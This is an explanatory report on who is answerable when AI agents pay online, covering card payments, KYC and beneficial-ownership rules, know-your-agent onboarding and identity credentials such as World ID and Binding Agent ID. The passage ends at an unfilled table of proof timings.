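# Human-of-record requirements for AI agents that pay and identify themselves online

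## What is a human of record, and why would an AI agent need one?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, and by late 2026 those tasks include shopping and paying. The human of record is the person recorded as answerable for what an agent does. Eventually an agent will buy something its user did not want, and somebody will have to answer for the purchase. Banks, shops and payment companies usually require a human of record, but their rules differ and they do not always mean the same thing by the term.

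Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes a customer who sets up a shopping assistant, receives the wrong item, and may have to pay anyway. The bank reasons as if the customer had lent a credit card to a friend who came back with the wrong thing. "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility," Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-checking company Nametag, told Kiplinger. That is a broad statement, and refund rights vary by country and type of payment, but it probably describes a bank's starting position.

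*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The user had authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman lists five parties who could plausibly bear the loss: the user, for being vague; the AI company, if its model misunderstood the request; the merchant, whose agent negotiated a worse deal for the user; the platform, which ranked the offers; and the payment provider, which moved the money. In Wagman's view, no rule yet determines which of them should bear it. Both cases are hypothetical, but neither involves a thief or a dishonest shop.

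### Four roles in one phrase

"Human of record" is a descriptive label, not a settled legal term. Banks use the term "customer," card companies use "cardholder," and lawyers use "principal" (the person or business on whose behalf an agent acts). The "human" can also be a company, since a company can own an account and a court can order it to pay. But someone inside the company has to watch the screen, and that person's name may not appear anywhere in the records.

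The phrase is convenient, but it runs together four roles:

- The account holder owns the account that the money comes from.
- The authoriser gives the agent permission, for one purchase or for a range of them.
- The overseer watches what the agent does and can stop it.
- The loss-bearer pays when it goes wrong.

Someone who buys shoes with their own card holds the first three roles, and usually the fourth as well unless a refund rule shifts the loss to someone else. With an agent, different parties can easily hold each role. Suppose a small architecture firm has a company card and an agent that orders office supplies. The firm is the account holder. The authoriser is a freelance office manager, who set the agent up with a limit of $2,000 a month. The overseer is an outside IT contractor, who receives the agent's alerts and has the only login that can switch it off. The loss-bearer is the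 company that sells the agent, which has promised in its contract to refund mistaken orders. One night the agent orders forty desk lamps where the manager wanted four. The card records identify the firm and the setup logs identify the manager, but only the contractor could have stopped the order that night, and the seller pays for the mistake.

So it matters which of the four a given rule is meant to achieve. A rule that identifies the account holder gives the police or a court somebody to find, but it doesn't by itself get anyone to look at the orders.

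### What an agent is, and what it lacks

*Designing Loyalty*, by Genasci Smith, Wu and King, distinguishes agents from chatbots by how they respond to a prompt. Both run on the same kind of language model, but a chatbot returns text and waits, while an agent chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, using outside tools and databases.

For payments, a slightly different boundary is more useful. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) draws it at the capacity to start, or materially shape, a transaction under delegated authority. This test has little to do with intelligence, so a very capable customer-service bot falls outside the boundary if it cannot create obligations, and a short script with access to a wallet may fall inside.

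In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, the payments writer Birch (2026) says that AI agents have no money, rights or liabilities, at least for now, so behind every agent is a legal entity whose account pays. In law, though, "agent" ordinarily means a person or firm, such as a broker, who acts for a principal and owes the principal duties. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies that body of law to AI agents, together with the economic theory of principals and agents. The comparison is helpful on questions of authority but less so on who pays, because a principal can claim compensation from a broker who ignored instructions, while software has nothing to pay with.

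Delegation also tends to be layered. An agent may rely on one company's model, another's data, a wallet operated by a third, and perhaps other agents. Gong argues that one must therefore now ask whether every economically important step stayed within what the principal had allowed, as well as whether the person or account had authorisation.

### How a card payment works

OpenAI's agents pay with ordinary Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards, so the old card system still matters. A typical card payment has five parties. The cardholder uses the card, and the issuing bank provides it and holds or lends the money. The merchant is paid through a processor, the bank or firm that handles its card payments. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the cardholder's side and the merchant's side and sets the rules both have agreed to follow.

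When the cardholder pays, the merchant sends the card details and the amount to its processor, which passes them through the network to the issuing bank. The bank checks that the account is open, that there is enough money or credit, and that the payment does not look like fraud. It then approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds, and if it approves, the money moves later. The payments industry calls the bank's approval an "authorisation", which is different from the permission a cardholder gives an agent.

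If the cardholder disputes the charge, the issuing bank can reverse it through the network, which is called a chargeback. The merchant loses the money unless it can defeat the claim with evidence, such as proof of delivery. The networks sort disputes by reason, such as the cardholder never agreeing to the payment, the goods never arriving, or the goods not being as described. Wagman's holiday fits none of these reasons well. The issuing bank is also badly placed to judge the dispute. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), an account of a discussion at a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

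### What a digital signature proves

Several newer payment systems try to fill that gap with digital signatures, which rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

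To sign a message *m*, a person's device computes the hash *H(m)* and combines it with a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature *s*. Anyone with the matching public key can then check *s* against *m*. The check succeeds only if that private key produced *s* from exactly that message. If a user signs "flights and hotel, at most $5,000" and somebody later changes the limit to $50,000, the hash changes and the check fails.

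This shows only that whoever controlled a certain key signed a certain message. To link the key to a named person, somebody has to have checked that person's identity and vouched for the link. They can do so with a credential, a digitally signed statement about a person, business or agent that others can check. The vouching can be worthless even when the cryptography is sound. Birch warns that an agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the chain of authority behind the agent starts with a shell company.

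### Identity, permission and responsibility

Merchants used to ask who placed an order. Birch thinks they now have three questions: which agent they are dealing with, whose agent it is, and whether that person or business gave the instruction. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Group's enterprise technology arm, gave almost the same list at a conference that Gordon (2026) covers in *'Know your agent'*: who the agent is, who it belongs to, and who authorised it. In each list, two questions concern identity and one concerns permission. Neither list covers who pays if an agent's order only partly matches what was authorised.

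Signatures can help prove identity and permission, but lawmakers, courts or the parties to a contract still have to decide who is responsible. Two countries could accept the same signed record of the $5,000 holiday and make different parties pay for it.

Wagman is similarly cautious about signed mandates, the records that some payment protocols keep of what a user allowed. A signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or was uninfluenced by anyone else's incentives. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Google's protocol. Its records can show what information each participant had, but they don't help when the agent buys something the user did not approve.

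### Why a separate rule was unnecessary before

Online shops managed without a special rule about who was answerable for a purchase because a person completed the checkout. That person logged in, looked at the basket, entered a card number and pressed "buy", both checking the order and giving permission for it. The card was generally their own, and any later dispute about money could start with them. Wagman describes payments as built on the assumption that a human decides, at the moment of payment, that they want this purchase.

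The assumption was never completely true. Subscriptions renew while the customer is asleep, and employees spend their employers' money every day. But a subscription has a known seller and usually a known price, which leaves little to decide. An employee does have discretion, but the employer can ask them what happened and can discipline or dismiss them. Trading algorithms are perhaps the closest precedent. Gong points out that they usually run inside an institution, under its risk controls, with brokers and exchanges between them and everyone else. A consumer's shopping agent has discretion like an employee's, but there is no employee to question or discipline, and the agent doesn't run inside a trading firm with such controls.

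An AI agent is also less predictable than the systems it connects to. It can give different answers to the same prompt, while a payment system has to return the same answer every time, according to an International Monetary Fund note that Gordon cites.

The need for a human of record comes from banks and merchants, who want someone they can identify and hold responsible for a debt, and from the law that governs them. It is not a technical requirement. Gong notes that on public blockchains, software-controlled addresses can already use financial services without any human-facing account.

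OpenAI has kept the old assumption for now. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 13, describes a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the agent helps to find and prepare the purchase. The user then reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and the wallet substitutes a payment token for the card number. As described, the user is still the account holder, authoriser and overseer.

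This arrangement may not last. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and Wagman thinks they should, since an agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Customers seem likely to want this too. As they delegate more, they will stop overseeing each purchase at checkout, and human oversight will have to be provided in some other way.

### How much agents buy

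Meta released its personal agent Muse on September 8, 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an assistant that acts proactively on people's goals. Six weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, a quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits in the first week. These are the company's own figures, and the 10 million may include people who never let the agent buy anything.

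OpenAI's agents, called Dots, are officially more widely available. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on December 2 that they were available worldwide on the Plus plan, as well as on the Pro and business plans. However, only Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve purchases through the wallet, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

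The best evidence on completed purchases comes from merchants. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) uses data from the fraud-prevention company's own merchant network and counts an order only if the agent handled it through to payment. Between November 26 and 30, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Their average order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's figure. The two figures are not really independent, though, because The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) relays a Forter estimate that Muse placed 53% of agent orders. Only 20% of agent orders in the week of November 23 went through a protocol built for commerce. Most of the rest presumably went through the same checkout pages people use.

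Forter's multiple of 197 mostly reflects how little agents bought in 2025. On Black Friday 2026, agents placed about one in 6,150 orders, or roughly 0.016%, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). If that figure and Forter's multiple described the same shops, which they may not, the share a year earlier would have been around one in a million.

Traffic figures are much larger and easy to misread. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that visits to American retail sites from AI sources had risen 91% in a year, and that these visits led to a purchase 72% more often than others did. But Adobe counted people who clicked on a link, typically after asking a chatbot for advice, and they could still press "buy" themselves. The retail software company commercetools did measure agent traffic, and found that it had quadrupled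 in a month, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*. That traffic includes browsing and price comparison as well as buying.

When agents place one order in 6,150, a shop can fix their mistakes by hand or refund them out of goodwill. Another year of growth at Forter's rate would raise the agents' share to about one order in thirty. Growth from such a small base rarely repeats, so that is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, but even a tenth of that share would be about one order in three hundred.

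## How do know-your-customer rules connect an agent to a person?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules link an agent to the customer whose account it pays from. They require banks and other financial firms to identify their customers and verify who they are. Governments wrote the rules to fight money laundering and terrorist financing, and most of the checks happen when somebody opens an account. An agent that later pays from the account does so under the customer's name, and the identification rules don't require the bank to ask whether the agent exists. Once shops can no longer refund agents' mistakes out of goodwill, somebody will have to look up whose account paid, and the name will usually be on record because of these rules.

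### What an American bank asks for

An individual who opens a bank account in the United States must first supply a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number, which for most people is their taxpayer number. The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the government's online copy of the regulation, gives the bank a reasonable time to verify these details. The bank can look at a driver's licence or passport, or compare the details with a credit agency's files or a public database. It needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It also checks the name against official lists of suspected terrorists, and keeps the identifying details until five years after the account closes.

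For a company, the bank collects a name, a business address and a taxpayer number, and it can ask for a document such as the articles of incorporation. These prove that the company exists but may not lead to anyone inside it. American banks once had no general duty to look further, and FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) blamed that gap for letting criminals and kleptocrats use the financial system anonymously. FinCEN is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the part of the US Treasury that writes these rules. Since May 2018, banks have had to identify a company's "beneficial owners", the individuals behind it. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines them as:

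- each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly
- one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive or treasurer, often called the control person

FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* (CDD stands for customer due diligence) explains that a company has between one and five beneficial owners: up to four people who own at least 25% each, plus one person who runs the company. If five people own 20% each, none of them reaches the threshold, and the bank has to record only the person who runs the company.

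Whoever opens the account supplies the names. This person may be an employee with no stake in the company, and certifies the names only to the best of their knowledge. The bank has to verify the identity of each person on the list, but it can take the company's word that these are the right people unless it knows something that casts doubt on this. If the company lists Jane Doe as owning 40% of the firm, the bank checks her identity but usually not her ownership.

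The rule exempts publicly traded companies, regulated banks, state-regulated insurers and some other customers from naming anyone. Nonprofits have to name only a control person. If an agent belongs to a listed company, the bank's files may name the company but no person.

If three architects own 45%, 35% and 20% of the architecture firm whose agent ordered forty desk lamps, its bank will record the two larger owners and a control person, who can be one of those two. It probably won't record the freelance manager who set the agent up, unless the manager also opened the account. American banks have to look into people with authority over a company's account, such as signatories, only when they can't verify the company in other ways. The bank has no reason to record the IT contractor who could have switched the agent off, and none of the required details describes the agent.

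### Fewer checks in the United States, more in Europe

American banks had hoped that a federal database of company owners would help them check these answers, according to Sanneh's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026). Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to deal with anonymous shell companies, and from January 2024 it required tens of millions of companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted American companies in an interim rule of March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only some foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their non-American owners.

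Banks must still ask companies that open accounts who owns them, but less often. Under the 2016 rule, a bank had to identify a company's owners each time the company opened an account. In February 2026, FinCEN issued an order that lets the bank do so only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. The order saves a lot of needless paperwork, but it also means that a company that opened its first account in 2019 can open one for its agent today using the ownership information it gave then.

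On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors justify it, and would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. None of the three changes concerns software. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

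The European Union is tightening its rules with *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which takes effect on July 10, 2027. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) explains that the regulation replaces the different rules that the 27 member states had developed. It covers crypto companies as well as banks, as Nonnemann notes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. Article 20, *Customer due diligence measures* (2024), requires firms to identify a company's beneficial owners, defined as the natural persons who ultimately own or control it. Article 23, *Timing of the verification of the customer and beneficial owner identity* (2024), requires firms to verify identities before the business relationship starts, while American banks may finish verifying them afterwards.

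Article 22, *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024), matters most for agents. It requires a firm to identify its customer, the people for whose benefit a transaction takes place, and anyone "purporting to act on behalf of the customer". That last category seems more likely to cover the person who sets up an AI agent than the agent itself. Although the agent acts on the customer's behalf in the ordinary sense, the firm must collect a natural person's names, place and date of birth, and nationality, and software has none of these. This reading would still help identify the authoriser, since the architecture firm's freelance manager might then appear in the customer file. It is unclear whether supervisors will read the article that way.

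On September 30, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA) published *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), which set out what information firms must collect and which sources and electronic identification they may rely on. European firms can still compare customers' answers with the EU's central ownership registers. Firms file "discrepancy reports" when an entry conflicts with what they know. But Boffa (2026) writes in *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports* that the registers may be lenient about reports on older entries, because a new format won't apply to those immediately.

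### Attaching an agent to a customer

KYC rules leave a gap between the customer and the software, and some payment companies have started to fill it with checks that the industry calls know your agent (KYA). One of them is zerohash, which provides infrastructure for crypto and for stablecoins, tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. zerohash (2026) launched a set of payment tools for agents on July 30, and zerohash's *Agentic Suite (Beta)* gives an overview of them. Its direct clients are platforms, meaning other businesses that build products on its service and submit information about their own customers. zerohash's *Know your Agent (KYA)* sets out the procedure:

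1. **Verify the customer.** The platform submits an individual's name, birth date, address and identification number, or a company's details along with its beneficial owners and control persons. In the sample request for a company, the platform also reports that each of these people passed an identity check and a sanctions check, and when.
2. **Attach the agent.** The platform links the agent to that customer and gives it an identifier, a name, a type and a creation date. It can add a description of the agent's purpose, which zerohash recommends as evidence in case of a dispute.
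3. **Obtain a signed agreement.** The customer signs a document, separate from the general terms of service, which acknowledges that they are giving an autonomous agent authority to transact and that they accept liability for its actions.
4. **Set permissions and limits.** The platform chooses which products the agent may use, so that an agent can have permission to pay but not to withdraw, and it caps how much the agent may move. The sample agent has a limit of $2,000 per 24 hours and $20,000 per 30 days.

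This procedure goes well beyond what KYC rules require. Someone with a complaint about a particular agent could, with zerohash's help, trace the agent to a customer who agreed in writing to answer for it. The procedure records the same customer as account holder, authoriser and loss-bearer, but it doesn't require an overseer.

The accountable customer can be a "human or business", according to zerohash. A business normally has to identify its owners and control persons, but zerohash offers a reduced tier that waives this for platforms with explicit approval from its compliance and legal teams. For an agent on that tier, zerohash's records might identify only a company, not the people behind it. The waiver is probably possible because zerohash is a licensed money transmitter. FinCEN's list of institutions subject to the ownership rule includes banks, credit unions, mutual funds, and securities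 and futures brokers, but not money transmitters.

The onboarding field most relevant to supervision is the agent's type. The platform enters a value such as autonomous, scripted or hybrid, which zerohash says flags whether a human is ever in the loop. The platform can evidently report that no human is, and the documentation describes no consequence. The customer signs the same agreement, and the agent can have the same limits. An optional field records the email address of whoever manages the agent, if that isn't the customer's main contact. The documented steps don't include sending a test alert, asking who would receive one, or checking that anybody could stop a payment in time. zerohash or the platform may do some of this later, but a customer can complete the documented onboarding without it. Accepting liability gives the customer a reason to supervise the agent, but it isn't evidence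 that they do.

The spending limits are the part most likely to help when nobody reads the agent's alerts, since they still cap what it can move. But zerohash sets them separately for each agent, and the documentation mentions no combined cap. A customer with five agents on the sample limits could lose $10,000 in a day.

### Recognising other companies' agents

Johnny Ayers, chief executive of the identity company Socure, says a know-your-agent (KYA) framework should establish what the agent is, confirm what it may do, maintain accountability for every action, and continuously monitor its behaviour against approved limits (PYMNTS, *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*, 2026). By that standard, zerohash's onboarding covers identity and permission fairly well and assigns accountability by contract, but it can't cover continuous monitoring because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

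The card networks have concentrated instead on how one company can recognise another company's agent. In September 2026 Ant International, the global payments arm of Ant Group, began working with Mastercard and Visa on a shared framework, as Gordon reports. They want card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise trusted agents across each other's systems, and are working through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. They have announced a collaboration, not a finished standard. If it succeeds, recognition of an agent will extend much further than a record in zerohash's system, and a merchant could use it when deciding whether to trust the agent. But that recognition will be only as reliable as the checks done by the company that enrolled the agent.

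*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots that show how this works in practice. In the first, Visa is working with BILL, whose software manages companies' finances, and Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect what customers owe them. When an agent starts an invoice payment, Billtrust authenticates the agent through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL can then complete the payment. The pilot covers only approved invoices, so somebody has presumably accepted the debt before the agent acts.

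The other pilot gives a person a clearer role. Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, tested an agent belonging to Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company. The agent managed the euros in the company's Frankfurt account and could request currency trades as needed. Kinexys first verified the agent's identity and authority, then compared each request with a mandate digitally signed by Hyundai Card. Kinexys's own agent could then execute the trade, escalate it to a human, or refuse it. This resembles oversight more than anything in zerohash's onboarding does, though Daly's article doesn't specify which company the human reviewer works for or how often a request would reach them. The case was also easy because J.P. Morgan knew exactly who its customer was and each side had only one agent.

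### When nobody is behind the name

These schemes all rely on some firm having identified the customer correctly, and on the customer still being active. A company can keep its registration and bank account after everyone involved has stopped paying attention. The control person on file may have retired, and under FinCEN's relief the bank need not ask again who controls the company until it has a reason to. Such a company used to do very little because someone had to log in before it could buy anything, but an agent can keep it trading with no person actively involved.

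A person can also lend their name to a business that someone else controls. A FinCEN FAQ requires a company to identify its real owners, not "nominees" or "straw men", but it also lets the bank rely on what the company says unless the bank has reason to doubt it. The nominee is a real person with a genuine passport, so they will usually pass an identity check. Under a procedure like zerohash's, the nominee might also sign the liability agreement. Someone trying to recover their money could then find that the signatory knows nothing about the agent and can't pay.

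Banks have another chance to catch this, because they must monitor accounts for suspicious transactions. Agents seem likely to make this monitoring harder. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server might look suspicious, although it is routine for an agent. If banks adjust their systems to let such purchases through, they will probably lose some of the signs that the customer isn't really there.

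An agent can become detached from its owner without any dishonesty. Suppose an employee sets up an agent to buy market data, then leaves for another job without telling anyone about it. Identity checks are of little use here because everything in the file is true. The company is real, its owners are correctly recorded, and it did accept liability. zerohash's documentation mentions no expiry date for the agreement or the permissions, and the spending limits reset. At the sample limit of $20,000 per 30 days, the agent could spend about $240,000 in a year if the account held that much. A forgotten agent is a failure of processes and controls, which is where Benson Wong, head of digital at JPMorgan Private Bank, said the trouble always lay. According to Gordon, he said he had never seen an agent's technology cause a bad outcome.

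### Paying without an account

Some agents can pay without going through a bank or a card company at all. x402 is a protocol for paying over the web, usually with stablecoins. It takes its name from an old and little-used web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". A typical payment works like this:

1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast or an article.
2. The server replies with the 402 code, a price and the address where it wants the money.
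3. The agent signs a payment with its wallet's private key and sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
4. The server, or a service working for it, checks the signature and settles the payment, and the server sends the data.

This suits small purchases by software, because the agent doesn't need a subscription or a card. zerohash also offers a streaming version. The agent signs one authorisation with a spending cap, and the system charges for actual use as it occurs. The exchange requires a valid signature but not a name.

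Whether anyone can connect the key to a person depends on who set up the wallet. If the agent pays through zerohash, there is a verified customer on file. But people can also hold their own keys, often called a self-held wallet. A person or a program can create one on a computer in a few seconds without applying to a company. Gong contrasts this with conventional finance, where an agent can't take part until it has gone through account opening, KYC screening and a decision about who is liable. Gong also maintains that the legal principal is always a human or an institution. That is probably right legally, but with a self-held wallet there may be no record of who the principal is.

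KYC rules apply where crypto meets regulated companies, such as when somebody buys stablecoins with money from a bank account. Under the new EU regulation, crypto companies will have to check customers who make one-off transactions of €1,000 or more, according to a European Parliament summary. At one cent per request, an agent could make 100,000 requests before spending that much, and the check would apply only if a crypto company took part in the payment. In the United States, FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed customer identification requirements in June 2026 under the country's new stablecoin law, American Legal Blogger reports. But someone who receives stablecoins from another user may never deal with the issuer. FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on more cross-border payments and to cover cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN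 Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

For now, this gap matters more for agents that buy data and computing than for agents that buy consumer goods. OpenAI's agents pay with ordinary cards, so the account belongs to an identified customer even when nobody supervised the purchase. An agent with a self-held wallet can buy only from sellers that accept stablecoins, but if it causes harm, the victim may have only a blockchain address for tracing the person responsible.

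## How can a merchant tell that a real person stands behind an agent?

A merchant sees an agent's web request but not the bank's files, which may show exactly whose account the agent pays from. A request from a family's shopping agent can look the same as one from a ticket scalper with a thousand bots. To treat the two differently, the merchant needs some evidence of who is behind the agent. Several organisations now offer credentials for this, but they prove quite different things, and none proves that anybody is watching the agent.

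### From issue to revocation

A credential normally involves an issuer who signs it, a holder who keeps it and a verifier who checks it. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, adds a delegate, who acts for the holder under a signed grant. Suppose Maria wants an agent to buy her a camera for at most $800:

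1. An issuer, such as her bank, checks her identity and signs a statement about it.
2. The agent generates a pair of keys. Maria signs a grant that contains the agent's public key, the $800 limit and an expiry date, which binds the permission to that key.
3. The agent presents the credential and the grant to a camera shop. It also signs a fresh random number from the shop, to show that it holds the private key and hasn't merely copied the documents.
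4. The shop checks the signatures, decides whether it trusts the issuer, and compares the purchase with the grant.
5. The grant lapses on its expiry date. If Maria changes her mind earlier, she revokes it, and a public status list records the change.

Saavedra Martinez writes the shop's check as a function, *Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S)*, which returns true or false. *C* is the set of credentials, *π* is the proof that the agent controls the right keys, *Δ* is the chain of grants, *P* is the shop's policy, and *S* is the current revocation status. The policy determines which issuers the shop trusts.

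Revocation is probably the weakest stage, because it works only if the shop checks the status list before each sale. Short expiry dates help. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, expects businesses to give agents narrow authority for short periods, and sometimes to withdraw it almost immediately.

### Four credentials compared

| Credential | What a valid one proves | What it leaves open |
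| --- | --- | --- |
| World ID for agents | Some unique human registered the agent's wallet | Who that human is and what they allowed |
| Authenticated delegation | A logged-in user gave this agent certain permissions | How well anyone checked the user's identity |
| Verifiable legal entity identifier | An organisation stands behind the agent, and someone with a suitable role authorised it | Whether that person supervises the agent |
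| Trusted Agent Protocol | A known operator's agent sent the request | Whether the customer wanted this purchase |

World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to establish that each is a unique human. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate that proof to their agents, as Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that World announced a package for banks on October 18. The package combines AgentKit with World's app and a check for Zoom calls, as FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) explains.

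Browserbase, a company that rents web browsers to agents, documents how it checks AgentKit proofs. The user first visits an Orb, World's iris scanner, and registers a wallet address in AgentBook, a public list on World's blockchain. When the agent wants a browser, it signs a message with the wallet's key. Browserbase checks that the message hasn't expired, works out which address signed it, and looks the address up in AgentBook. It learns that a registered human is behind the agent, but not the human's name.

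Setting limits per person instead of per agent is a good defence against scalpers. The search service Exa counts use per anonymous human, so two agents with the same World ID share one limit, according to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*. Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit* describes World's trial sale of 500 hats, one per verified human. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, and running extra agents didn't get anyone an extra hat. But if an agent ordered the wrong hat, the World ID wouldn't tell the shop whom to ask, so the shop would have to rely on the delivery address.

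Merchants probably can't insist on this credential yet. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are unique humans, as EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes. World has also struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

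Authenticated delegation builds on existing login systems. OAuth is the standard that lets someone give an app limited access to another service, such as permission to read a calendar. The user logs in and approves the request, and the app receives a token that it can show instead of a password. OpenID Connect adds a token that identifies the user. Neither was designed for agents. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that the identity token describes only humans, and that the access token doesn't describe what an agent can do. South and colleagues (2025) proposed another token that identifies the agent, lists its capabilities and records the delegation. A merchant could then trace the agent to a user's account, but a bank that checked a passport knows much more about its user than an email provider that asked for a phone number.

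The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is interested in a similar approach. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents and asked for comments. The paper doesn't oblige merchants to check anything.

For business purchases, a supplier may care more about the company than about the employee. More than 3.4 million organisations have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies them and their owners. Kech, chief executive of GLEIF, the foundation that oversees these codes, recommends a signed digital version called the verifiable LEI. In Kech's example of an importer in Rotterdam, a hardware key can prove that a particular agent runs on a particular device, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer or that whoever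 authorised it had the right to. The verifiable LEI's chain of signatures leads back to a verified individual in a verified organisation.

This is the best of the four at identifying who authorised an agent on a business's behalf. The architecture firm with the forty desk lamps could give its freelance manager a credential for the role, but the system began in capital markets, so a firm that small may never have applied for an identifier. Kech also argues that the law is mostly ready for agents and that only proof of authorisation is missing. That seems too optimistic, since proving who authorised Wagman's holiday wouldn't settle who should pay for it.

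Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Billtrust uses in its invoice pilot, lets a merchant identify the company that operates an agent. The agent signs its web requests, and the merchant checks the signature against the public key of an operator that Visa has approved. If the agent misbehaves, the merchant at least knows which company to contact. A request can also carry details that help the merchant recognise a returning customer. Payment mandates, covered in the next section, deal with what the customer wanted.

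### Tying an agent to a liable person

Lin and colleagues think existing systems lack a link between an agent's actions and a person liable for them. Their research prototype, Binding Agent ID (BAID), is meant to prove to a stranger both who was operating an agent and which program the agent ran.

On one view, there are two ways to assign responsibility for an agent's actions. Either the agent itself is liable, which would require legal personhood, or it is a tool bound to a person or organisation. Only the second would be practicable, because AI has no legal personhood and the law attributes an agent's actions to its principal. On this view, agents also need stricter binding than ordinary software. An owner's login is enough for a word processor, but an agent's decisions affect strangers, who need proof they can check for themselves that the user authorised critical actions. A signature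 alone isn't enough, because someone who steals the key can run different code and still sign as the agent.

The first part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that the user should be liable, because the developer and the platform are legal persons too. BAID assumes that the user should be liable and then builds the evidence for it.

The binding works as follows:

1. The user's device scans their face, fingerprint or iris and stores a numerical template of it in the agent's configuration file.
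2. The user passes an identity check based on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. This gives them an identifier on a blockchain without publishing their name.
3. The user registers the agent under that identifier. The agent's own identifier combines a fingerprint of its program, a hash of the configuration file, the user's identifier and a readable name. Anyone who changes the program breaks the match.
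4. After another biometric check, the user signs a credential that sets out the task, the permissions and how long they last.
5. When the agent deals with a merchant, it sends this credential and a proof covering the face check, the configuration file and every turn of the task so far.

The face check compares two lists of 128 numbers, *v* from the camera and *w* from the stored template. It succeeds if the lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction: (*v · w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖) ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is the threshold. A "zero-knowledge virtual machine" runs the check and produces a proof that the check ran correctly. Each later proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can skip, repeat or reorder steps. The agent can also prove that a reply came from a particular server, such as OpenAI's.

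Lin and colleagues tested this on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory:

| Step | Time to create the proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
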